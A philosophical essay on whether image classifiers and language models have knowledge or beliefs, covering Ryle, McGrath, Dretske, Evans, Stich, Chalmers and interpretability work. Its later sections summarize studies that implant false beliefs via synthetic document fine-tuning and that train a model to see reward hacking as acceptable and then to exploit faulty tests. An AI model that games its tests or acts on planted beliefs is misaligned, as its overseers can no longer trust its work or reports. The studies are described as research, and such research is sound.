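Ryle also distinguished intelligent practices from habits because in an intelligent practice each performance changes the later ones. Once training ends, classifying one fish no longer changes how the classifier processes the next. By this standard, the classifier was closer to having know-how during training.

Ryle also thought that know-how comes in degrees, whereas people learn a truth more or less at once. This contrast is much weaker in a network. Training may gradually raise a classifier's accuracy from 50% to 98%, and it raises the probability that a language model gives to "Baku" gradually too. A probability of 0.3 doesn't mean that the model knows part of the fact, but the model still learns the fact as gradually as the classifier learns to sort well. How gradually a network learns something is therefore a poor guide to which kind of knowledge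 it has acquired.

Williams (2008) takes a middle position in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, concluding that know-how only sometimes consists in knowledge of facts. Recognition could then be factual knowledge in some cases and not in others, depending on how a particular person or network does it.

### Facts as abilities

Piccinini and Hetherington reverse intellectualism in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, arguing that knowledge-that is a kind of know-how. They say that to know a fact is to know how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact itself, use it to guide action, and store traces of it. On this view, recognizing dogs and knowing that they have two eyes would again be the same kind of knowledge, but a practical kind.

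Their account depends on what makes an internal state a representation. They ask for a system of states with five features:

1. Relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented.
2. The states carry information about those things, in the weak sense of raising the probability that something is the case.
3. Signals from the things can activate the states.
4. Some of the states can occur without such a signal.
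5. The states can guide action towards the things because of the other four features.

The classifier plausibly has the first three. In InceptionV1, for example, curve detectors for neighboring orientations respond to similar curves, and a real curve in front of the camera can activate them. The fourth is more difficult. Piccinini and Hetherington give the example of the blind spot, a part of the visual field where the brain receives no input because the retina has no receptors there. The brain extrapolates what is probably there from the surroundings. A generative model does something similar when it fills in the missing half of a dog's face, but the classifier can't do anything comparable, and it has no memory of earlier photographs.

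The classifier also doesn't act on dogs or fish. An engineer could connect it to a feeding machine that drops biscuits for dogs and flakes for fish, and its states would then guide action. However, Piccinini and Hetherington distinguish content that a system acquires for itself from content that its users assign, and people supplied the labels "dog" and "fish". An animal that learned from its own mistakes which creatures eat biscuits would have a better claim to knowledge.

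A language model has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can produce "Baku" when nothing from the city is affecting it, so it clearly has the fourth feature. Whether it has the third is doubtful, because it has only ever received text about Baku.

Even if Piccinini and Hetherington are right, their account shows only that recognition and factual knowledge belong to the same broad category. Riding a bicycle and doing long division are both know-how, but studying one teaches us little about the other. Piccinini and Hetherington's list of abilities is more useful. The classifier can respond to a dog, but it cannot represent anything about dogs when none is present, or use the same information for several purposes. If knowing a fact involves all of these abilities, recognition provides only some of them.

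### Knowing what a dog looks like

Recognition seems to involve knowing how things look, but it is unclear whether this is knowledge of a fact. In *Knowing What Things Look Like*, McGrath considers a shopper who sees some avocados and immediately knows what they are. On the simplest ability theory, knowing what avocados look like is just being able to recognize them by their look.

McGrath's objection uses lookalikes. In *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace people with perfect copies. Someone living among the copies loses the ability to tell by sight that a human being is human, but still knows what human beings look like. A more ordinary case is a car whose 1983 and 1984 models differ only under the hood. The owner of a 1983 model can know what the 1984 model looks like without being at all inclined to identify one as a 1984.

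Whether a classifier's sensitivity to a certain look amounts to an ability to recognize dogs depends partly on what else is in the world. If the world were full of lifelike robot dogs, the same classifier, with the same weights, would often be wrong when it answered "dog", so it would have lost the ability to pick out dogs. Nobody could discover this loss by examining the weights, because the network would still be sensitive to the same look.

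McGrath takes a revised ability theory more seriously. On this theory, people know what avocados look like if they can look at an avocado and tell that it *looks like* one. A person who finds out about the robots can stop concluding "That's a dog" and still conclude "That looks like a dog". The classifier has a single output that we can read either way, and nothing in the network distinguishes the two conclusions.

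McGrath argues that even the shopper's instant recognition depends on knowing facts. The shopper knows that avocados have a certain look, that these things have it, and that in normal situations things with that look are avocados. Recognizing them doesn't require conscious reasoning. A friend called Dmitri, who comes from a place without avocados, might have seen them often enough to recognize the look again without ever connecting it with avocados. Dmitri seems not to know the fact that avocados look like this.

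If McGrath is right, human recognition contains a small piece of stored factual knowledge. In a classifier, the weight that connects a dog detector to the label "dog" lets the network sort its inputs, but it gives the network no knowledge about dogs because nothing else is attached to the label. When Dmitri learns the corresponding connection for avocados, he can use everything else he has heard about them, such as that people make guacamole from them.

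In *Looks and the immediacy of visual objectual knowledge*, Shieber offers two ways to resist the argument. Knowing what a thing looks like might not play the role in recognition that McGrath gives it, or it might play that role without involving any factual knowledge about looks. The second option is attractive in the case of animals, since it seems odd to say that a hawk knows facts about how mice look. McGrath replies, in a 2024 paper also called *Knowing What Things Look Like*, that such knowledge does not require a general concept of looks, so animals might have it after all. That would also make it easier to attribute such knowledge to a network, though a hawk can do much more with a mouse than label it.

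### Right without knowing why

Philosophers' standard example of recognition without reasons is the chicken sexer, a hatchery worker who separates male chicks from female ones soon after they hatch. In the philosophers' version, which probably underestimates real chicken sexers, these workers are nearly always right but have no idea which signs they respond to. They may even be wrong about how they do it, for example believing that they go by sight when they really go by smell.

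According to reliabilism, a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. A chicken sexer therefore knows that this chick is male, and if we treat the classifier's output as a belief, which is a large concession, the classifier knows that this is a dog. A language model that reliably answers "Baku" would know the capital of Azerbaijan for the same reason. Reliabilism thus treats recognition and recall alike, because its only test for either is how often the process gives the right answer.

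But there are many ways to describe the process. Suppose the tench network is right about 98% of anglers' photographs and 60% of photographs taken in aquariums. If nine photographs in ten come from anglers, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.942

If only half of them do, its accuracy is 0.79. The same network processes any particular photograph in the same way in both cases. Whether it identifies this tench by a reliable process depends on whether we describe the process as classifying anglers' photographs, classifying fish, or responding to fingers. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It also arises for language models. A model may be reliable about capitals and unreliable about the birthplaces of minor athletes, so whether we call it reliable depends on which questions we group together.

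Wilfrid Sellars thought that reliability was not enough for knowledge. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. A thermometer reliably responds to temperature without knowing that it is hot. For Sellars, a person who reports that something is green must also know that such reports are a good sign of green things in normal conditions. On this view, nobody can know something by observation without knowing many other things as well.

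A chicken sexer can have a reason for a judgment without discovering which signs it depends on. After seeing the hatchery's records, the sexer can say, "I'm right 98% of the time, and this chick looks male to me, so it's probably male." The classifier's designer could print its accuracy on the case, but that would give a reason only to the people who read it. They would then know from the output "dog" that the photograph contains a dog, much as they know the temperature from a thermometer.

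Sellars, like McGrath, thinks recognition depends on factual knowledge, but for a different reason. McGrath thinks that facts about looks explain how recognition gives us knowledge. Sellars thinks that a response counts as a claim only if it is connected to other claims. A language model comes closer to meeting that standard than the classifier does, because it can at least give a reason when asked. But the reason it gives might be plausible and still have had nothing to do with its answer.

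### From information to concepts

Fred Dretske tried to explain knowledge without starting from reasons. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he gave a strict condition for what a signal *r* tells a receiver who already has background knowledge *k*. The signal carries the information that *s* is F only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Suppose half the photographs show dogs and half show fish, and the classifier correctly labels 98% of each. When it outputs "dog", the probability that the photograph shows a dog rises from 0.50 to 0.98. That is enough for Piccinini and Hetherington's weaker notion of information, but not for Dretske's.

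Dretske had a good reason for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.98 were enough, the outputs for 35 unrelated photographs could each carry the information that its photograph shows a dog. But the probability that all 35 show dogs would be 0.98³⁵, or about 0.49, so the outputs together would not carry the information that every photograph does.

The condition is less strict than it looks, because the probability depends on which possibilities are open. If only dogs and fish ever appear before the camera, a classifier that would confuse dogs with wolves can still satisfy it. But the condition is still hard for language models to meet. If even one sentence in a thousand about capitals is wrong, and nothing marks it as wrong, a sentence saying that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan doesn't carry that information.

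Carrying information is only the first step towards having a concept. A photograph of a dog also carries information about the dog's pose, its color and the carpet underneath. A folder of photographs keeps all these details without grouping the dogs as the same kind of thing. Dretske thought that a system with the concept of a dog must keep only the information that something is a dog, together with whatever follows from that, and discard the rest. The classifier does this when it turns 784 pixel values into one of two labels.

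Dretske also needed to explain how a concept can be applied wrongly. He proposed that a state acquires its meaning during a learning period, when it comes to respond selectively to the information that something is a dog. If a wolf later activates the state, that is a mistake, because the state already means "dog". Jerry Fodor objected that a wolf would also have activated the state during the learning period if one had appeared. The state may therefore have meant "dog or wolf" from the beginning, in which case applying it to a wolf would not be a mistake.

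Labels partly answer Fodor in the case of the classifier's output, because training would have corrected the network if it had called a wolf a dog. They help less with a unit several layers down, which no one labeled. Dretske's theory therefore suits the classifier's judgment about the present photograph fairly well. It applies much less well to the general fact that dogs have two eyes, since he built it for perceptual knowledge of particular things.

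### Could physics tell us where knowledge is?

Alex Flint's posts on the subject begin without assuming that there are any beliefs or agents. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it would mean, in physical terms, to say that knowledge is accumulating in one region of a closed physical system, and rejects several answers because of counterexamples.

A representation doesn't have to look like what it represents. A map of a coastline in a computer's memory consists of zeros and ones, which look nothing like the coastline. The classifier's 78,702 parameters don't look like dogs or fish either.

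Mutual information avoids this problem. For two things A and B, it is

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

where H is entropy, the number of yes-or-no questions needed on average to find out what state something is in. Suppose a computer uses a camera to find an object that is equally likely to be in any of eight places, and records the place. The object's position has an entropy of 3 bits, the record has 3 bits, and the two together have only 3 bits, so the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. But light from the object also strikes the computer's metal case and leaves tiny traces there. With precise enough measurements, the case could turn out to have just as much information about the object, although it can't do anything with it.

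One reader pointed out that the traces in the case would disappear if we measured less precisely, while the computer's record would not. But the definition would still fail if we limited it to robust digital records, because a video camera that recorded everything would then have more knowledge than a person who had worked out how the filmed scene behaves.

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, therefore considers defining knowledge by its effect on action. Suppose a go-kart's computer sees a right turn ahead and prepares for it. If we could suddenly replace the turn with a left one, the go-kart would drive worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. A simpler go-kart, which drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects itself, would do equally well either way. It would still do so if it carried a hard drive full of sensor data.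 Flint suggests measuring knowledge by this loss:

loss = performance of a system that was there from the start − performance of a system moved there suddenly

The classifier loses no accuracy when it moves from one photograph to the next, because it processes each one separately. But if we moved it to a world where dogs have scales and fish have fur, it might label only 3% of photographs correctly, while a classifier trained in that world would label 98% correctly. The difference of 95 percentage points would show how closely training has fitted the first classifier to the look of our own dogs and fish.

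The test also improves on retraining the network with three-eyed dogs and looking for changed parameters. In a world where dogs have three eyes but are otherwise the same, our classifier might still get 98% right, as it does in the actual world. A classifier trained there might get 99%, because it could use the third eye as an extra clue. The original classifier wasn't trained on that clue, which explains the one-point difference, but its accuracy hasn't dropped, so its sorting doesn't depend on dogs having two eyes. By contrast, a language model moved to a world where the capital of Azerbaijan is Ganja would name the wrong capital, though it might get everything else right, because its success on that question depends on this particular fact.

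Flint rejects the definition using the example of a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coast. The ship sinks before anyone uses the map, so no action ever depends on it, but it would be strange to deny that the map contained knowledge. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner suggests that we call the map knowledge because we expect somebody could read it.

BERT's last layer contains information about where phrases start. A probe can read this information, but BERT hardly seems to use it there. If researchers can read the information but the rest of the network can't, it is odd to call it the network's own knowledge.

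Another reader thought Flint was asking too much of a single definition and suggested building up from very basic ones. Knowledge could be mutual information, and know-how could be the ability to take part successfully in a pattern, so that even a screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole. Information would then be accessible to a system if it helps the system pursue some goal. Flint liked the simplicity but replied that someone would now have to define a goal.

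The reader's approach lets us describe the classifier without first settling what "knowledge" means. The classifier has mutual information with its training photographs, it can take part in the pattern of sorting, and some of its information is accessible for that purpose. But the definitions are so broad that calling recognition knowledge no longer tells us much. People who disagreed about whether recognition is knowledge would still disagree about which further conditions matter.

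### Knowledge from the world and knowledge from text

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to consider an image classifier a better candidate for knowledge than a language model, though most people would probably favor the language model because it can answer questions. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant language models "instrumental knowledge", defined by a set of abilities, and contrast it with the ordinary "worldly" knowledge that people have. In January 2026, Paul connected worldly knowledge with sensory contact. If such contact is what matters, perception ranks above stored text, and a model that can describe many breeds of dog may lack something that a toddler gets from meeting a dog.

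An image classifier's connection to dogs is partly direct and partly dependent on people. The pixels in its training images come from light that real dogs reflected, so its connection is more direct than a language model's. But people chose the photographs, pointed the cameras and wrote the labels. A language model's text also goes back to people who saw things, though only through their descriptions.

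Sensory contact can't be sufficient for worldly knowledge, because a folder of photographs has that contact and knows nothing about the world. If worldly knowledge also requires some grasp of objects that last, move and affect one another, then the classifier has none, since it has learned nothing about what a dog does when it leaves the picture. Where knowledge comes from is a separate question from what a system can do with it. Any knowledge the classifier has comes from a worldly source but is instrumental in form, because it consists only of an ability to perform one task.

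Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject even the weaker claim about instrumental knowledge. "The map does not know the way home," they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. In their view, the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools, and the same is true of language models, which perform our tasks and have no tasks of their own. They also object to the word "instrumental", because psychologists use it for what animals learn about the effects of their own actions.

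The argument in *LLMs don't know anything* applies at least as well to the classifier, whose designers chose its only task. It therefore denies that either recognition or stored facts are knowledge when they occur in a network. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) similarly argues that the intelligence is in the humans, not the models. It reports that models and people gave starkly different answers to a new version of the Monty Hall puzzle, a well-known probability problem, but it expects the models to catch up soon. The difference in answers is therefore weak evidence of where the intelligence is.

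Being a tool doesn't by itself rule out knowledge. People breed and train sniffer dogs as tools for customs officers, but the dogs can still recognize the smell of explosives. If the dog has knowledge and the classifier doesn't, the reason must be another difference, such as that the dog has needs and acts on them. Goddu and colleagues also claim that language models are not agents at all, and their argument depends mostly on this claim.

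Goddu and colleagues also argue that no amount of prediction can provide a grasp of what it is to make something happen, a grasp that people develop through their own and others' actions. Someone who sees green, yellow and red lights repeat on a wall can predict the next color without understanding that the lights come from a traffic light outside, or what would change them.

The example shows that one can predict well without understanding the cause, but not that a predictor could never learn about causes. The record might include days when someone covered the window or the power failed, and a system that predicted the wall correctly on those days would have to capture some of what the lights depend on. A language model's training text also contains many reports of what people did and what happened next. Whether learning from such reports can replace acting for oneself is still disputed,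 and evidence about how children learn about causes can't settle it for a system that learns differently. The classifier has less opportunity to learn about causes, because its training photographs show dogs and fish but never what happens when somebody does something to them.

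## When does a stored association count as a belief?

On most accounts of knowledge, nobody can know that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan without believing it. A language model's weights store an association that takes it from "the capital of Azerbaijan" to "Baku". But an atlas also connects the two names, and it has no beliefs. So a stored association must do more than give the right answer to count as a belief. Philosophers have proposed several further requirements, and researchers can now test some of them on language models.

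### Thoughts that recombine

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which says that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G. For example, someone who can think that Baku is windy and that Tbilisi is crowded can also think that Baku is crowded. They don't have to believe it, because the constraint only concerns what people can think. Evans's reason was that a thought draws on separate abilities, such as an ability to think about Baku that contributes to every thought about the city.

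Evans's generality constraint requires the same internal representation of a thing to contribute to many different thoughts about it. A table that pairs countries with capitals fails this test, because its entry for Azerbaijan can only be used to look up that Baku is the capital. A language model seems to pass easily, since it can process any sentence about Baku. However, it might do so with a separate mechanism for each kind of sentence, which would not satisfy the constraint.

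Stephen Stich drew a related distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic ("below belief") states in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). People can usually become aware of their beliefs and combine them with almost any other belief to reach a conclusion. Subdoxastic states also carry information and help produce beliefs, but they lack both of these features. For example, the visual system uses small differences between the images in the two eyes to work out how far away a cup is. The person then believes that the cup is near, but is not aware of the differences and cannot use them in other reasoning.

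Stich also gave an example from grammar. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a grammatical rule, and the speaker believes that if English has this rule, a famous linguist is mistaken. It follows that the linguist is mistaken, but the speaker will not infer this, because the stored rule is isolated from the speaker's beliefs. InceptionV1's curve detectors are similarly isolated. They help detect dog heads, but the network cannot use the presence of a curve as a premise in any other reasoning.

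### The argument from distributed storage

Some philosophers doubted that neural networks could have beliefs, because of how they store information. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon described a network with 16 inputs, four neurons in the middle and one output. It learned to label 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Both networks labeled the original sentences correctly, but their weights differed throughout.

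The argument starts from ordinary explanations of behavior, which treat beliefs as separate things. Someone can lose one belief and keep the rest, or hold a belief without acting on it. Suppose Alice went to her office believing that she could send email from there and that her assistant was there. Given what she wanted, either belief could explain why she went, but she may have acted on only one of them. In the network, every weight contributes to every answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that no part of it stores "Dogs have fur", and that it makes no sense to ask whether that stored sentence or another one was active. On their argument, the network therefore has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, and people have none either if human memory works the same way.

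But facts can share all their weights and still be separable. Suppose the first number in a layer's output favors "Baku" and the second favors "Tbilisi". Azerbaijan has the key (1, 1), and Georgia has the key (1, −1). The weight matrix is the sum of a contribution from each fact:

W = [2, 2], [1, 1] + [1, −1], [2, −2] = [3, 1], [3, −1]

This turns Azerbaijan's key into (4, 2), which favors "Baku", and Georgia's key into (2, 4), which favors "Tbilisi". Every weight includes part of both facts, but subtracting Georgia's contribution changes the output for Georgia to (0, 0) and leaves the output for Azerbaijan at (4, 2). An engineer can therefore remove one fact without affecting the other.

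Localization results suggest that real models are somewhere in between. ROME can insert a new fact while mostly preserving the answers for similar subjects, but this gives little evidence of whether the original fact was separable. The Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B separates Obama from Trump, but switching it off disrupts many facts about him at once. Hochman and colleagues' backup layers raise a question much like the one about Alice, since either of two sets of layers could have retrieved the fact. Researchers could investigate which set the model used, so the question does make sense for a network.

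Early critics of the argument made similar points. Andy Clark pointed out that a network's activations can form distinct groups even when its weights do not. Paul Smolensky analyzed the weights of simple networks and argued that those storing the same sentence share a mathematical property that can't be seen in any single weight. Others, such as Daniel Dennett, denied that beliefs have to be separate internal items, since having a belief may just mean behaving in a pattern that the belief explains. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) also holds that a network can have beliefs without being organized around them, and that belief would remain central to explaining people even if their brains were not organized around beliefs.

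### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes finding a concept in a network from finding a proposition, which can be true or false. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition still doesn't show that the model believes it, because a model could represent "There is a war" as a belief, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers calls the study of these attitudes and their contents "propositional interpretability".

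The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the list would never end. The log could instead cover only currently active attitudes.

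Each current method provides part of this. Causal tracing examines a fact that researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders can list concepts that nobody was looking for, but they don't show how those concepts combine into propositions. Chalmers describes a promising attempt to combine them, in which one probe finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third finds which name goes with which country. The result might be the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

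Chalmers also matches a network's activations to active judgments and its weights to standing beliefs, which people keep even when asleep. By this standard, the dog-and-fish classifier could at most have active judgments about the photographs it is processing. Chalmers suggests a broader notion of attitudes under which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This notion helps explain what a machine does, but it doesn't determine whether the machine has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

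Herrmann and Levinstein propose four stricter standards for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy matters because the main reason to attribute beliefs to a language model is that true beliefs would explain its success. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on lies might reasonably believe some of them, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

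Coherence requires beliefs to fit together, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. If a model accepts "The cup is to the right of the dog", it should accept "The dog is to the left of the cup". Otherwise, it would be unclear what the model believed about the cup. The model should also have a view on whether combinations of sentences are true, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".

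Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works across topics, as researchers hope truth directions will. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each topic would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would find them hard to read. The use requirement is that the representation must affect what the model does in the way a belief should. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers change its representation of "Umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, it should recommend something else, perhaps a newspaper.

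Whether a model knows something also depends on the definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro et al., 2024) adapts several philosophical definitions to language models and reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists about them. Some definitions require more than a correct answer. For example, the model's other answers may have to be consistent with it, a requirement that stored facts often fail to meet.

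### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 who the parents of various celebrities were, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son.

The difference might arise because texts mention the celebrity much more often than the parent. Berglund and colleagues therefore also trained models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A model that had learned such a fact only with the name first almost never produced the name from the description, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models could, however, reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

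The reason may be the same as for ROME's one-way edits. Suppose Tom Cruise has the key k = (1, 0), his mother has the value v = (0, 1), and the layer connects them with

W = [0, 0], [1, 0]

Then Wk = (0, 1), which is the mother's value. But if the model starts from the mother, with (0, 1) as the key, the layer gives W(0, 1) = (0, 0) and retrieves nothing. The weights still contain the information needed for the reverse question. A person could recover it by exchanging the rows and columns of W, which gives a matrix that turns (0, 1) into (1, 0). The layer never performs this exchange, so the model cannot use the information.

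People also find some things harder to recall in reverse, such as the alphabet. But someone who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother will normally recognize that he is her son when they hear both names. A model might also accept the reversed statement when given both names, so failing to produce a name is weaker evidence against belief than rejecting the reversed statement. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse largely disappears when models also train on text with its order reversed. The curse therefore depends on the order in which models encounter facts and is not a fixed limit on what they can learn.

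### Following an edited fact to its consequences

Beliefs also have consequences for other beliefs. Someone who believes that Lily-Rose Depp is Johnny Depp's daughter, and then learns that Jack Depp is his son, should conclude that Jack and Lily-Rose are siblings. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 edits to test whether edited models make changes like this one. Methods that changed the weights often failed to change related facts consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

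*MQuAKE* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used questions that require several facts. For example, an edit that changes who a country's prime minister is should also change the answer to "Who is married to the country's prime minister?" After editing with ROME, GPT-J gave the new answer to more than 90% of direct questions about edited facts but correctly answered fewer than 10% of the multi-fact questions.

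These failures could also result from the position of the edit. If the model works out which country a question is about only after the edited layer, the edit will have no effect. Recognition in vision-language models may come too late in a similar way. The failures would then not show that unedited facts are equally isolated, so an edited model can be a poor guide to how a model holds the facts it learned in training.

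### How deeply does a model believe an implanted fact?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving models false beliefs. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and usually implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The first method puts a persuasive text in the prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, makes targeted edits to the model's weights, as ROME does. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

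Researchers tested how far an implanted claim influenced a model's other answers, whether it survived challenges, and whether the model represented it as it represents true statements. To test its influence on other answers, they implanted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about bakery safety rules, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out.

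Targeted editing usually failed these tests. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because Slocum and colleagues had to split each detailed story into many short claims that AlphaEdit could handle. Models given a persuasive prompt often used the false claim but tended to abandon it under pressure. Models trained on documents usually kept the claim, even when another model argued against it over four turns or when the prompt revealed that their training had included something false. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, reasoning longer before answering made little difference.

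The variety of documents also mattered. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, training on paraphrases of one text worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones. A model can therefore learn to repeat a claim without learning to use it. This somewhat supports the idea that a belief is more than a strong association between a question and an answer.

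Models never became fully consistent in how they treated the least plausible claims they were trained on. One model, trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. People can be inconsistent too, especially about things they have learned in different settings, but the model's answers do not fit a single stable belief about gravity.

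Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes, similar to the test suggested earlier for a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris. After document training, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. The probes often did the same when the claim was only in the prompt, even though models tended to give up those claims when challenged. A probe classifying a claim as true is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

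In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the probe may have detected that the generated documents used more words suggesting surprise than ordinary web pages do.

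Document training can also disturb other beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. To avoid training a new model for each fact, they taught one model to accept any fact placed inside a special tag in the prompt. They counted an answer as a success if it relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the original Qwen3-8B succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% after training with 10,000.

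The trained model was still more likely to abandon a fact when challenged than a model trained on documents about that fact. To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but not when the trained model did.

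This makes the trained model an odd case. The fact disappears when the tag does, so it seems more like a supposition than a belief. But a person who supposes something for the sake of argument usually remembers that they are only supposing it, and the lens showed no sign that the model does this. The fact is in the activations as long as the prompt contains it, and the weights store a general tendency to accept such facts.

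Beliefs should also affect how someone learns from later experience. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tests this with the claim that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before a test can fail. Models that learn to do this may also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then expressed this view in many contexts and defended it in debate.

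Next, they trained the model to exploit faulty coding tests. If it had fully accepted the claim, learning to cheat on these tests should not have made its other behavior worse. But it misbehaved more than a model that had never read the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Telling the model in a prompt during the coding training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehavior.

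The documents may have strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misbehavior while teaching it to approve of reward hacking. In a control experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to unrelated ethical views led models to adopt those views after they learned to hack. Training on documents may therefore be better at creating an association than at replacing one. The claim about reward hacking is also partly a value judgment, so the result may not apply to a plain fact such as the temperature for baking cakes. Still, the result shows that a model can pass the usual tests of belief depth while an older association still shapes what it learns.

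### Which contents can a model reason with and report?

The Jacobian lens also provides a more direct way to apply Evans's and Stich's tests. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it for Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in its activations *h* affects the model's final activations, averaged over many texts and later positions:

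J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying *h* by this matrix and passing the result through the model's usual output step gives every word in the vocabulary a score. A high score means that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Each word also has its own direction in the layer. This lets researchers replace one concept with another by exchanging the amounts of their directions:

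h_new = h + (c_B − c_A)v_A + (c_A − c_B)v_B

Here v_A and v_B are the directions for the two words, and c_A and c_B are the amounts present. If *h* contains 3 units of "Spanish" and none of "French", the exchange leaves it with none of "Spanish" and 3 units of "French", and everything else stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and made this exchange while it processed various questions.

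| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language after a French sentence is added | yes | yes |

The model used information about the passage's language in every task, but the exchange changed only the answers that required reporting the language or reasoning from it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes "Spanish" available for report and flexible reasoning. The automatic route is a good candidate for Stich's subdoxastic processing, because the model can use it to write Spanish without combining the passage's language with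 facts about authors.

The separation is less strict than in early vision, where nobody can report the differences between the images in their two eyes, even when asked. The model could continue a text with line breaks in about the right places even though no line length appeared in the lens, and changing the lens's representation of the length had no effect on the breaks. But when Gurnee and colleagues asked how long a line was, the number appeared in the lens, and changing it altered the answer from 46 to 65. The information could therefore become available for report when a question required it.

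Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the model's representations of countries in prompts such as "The capital of France is". The same replacement of "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. This is close to what Evans asked for, since one representation of a country contributes to many different thoughts. But across 192 tests with countries, animals, months and numbers, the exchange produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

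The lens can also reveal steps in an inference. When the model was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it represented "spider" without writing the word. Replacing its representation of "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps worked 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. At least some stored facts, such as the number of legs an ant has, can therefore contribute to inferences about things the prompt never names.

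But the model doesn't always need this route to retrieve a fact. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active word directions from Sonnet 4.5, it did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Its performance fell sharply when it had to produce the answer itself or work through several steps. Correct answers to multiple-choice questions are therefore poor evidence that a model can use its knowledge freely in reasoning.

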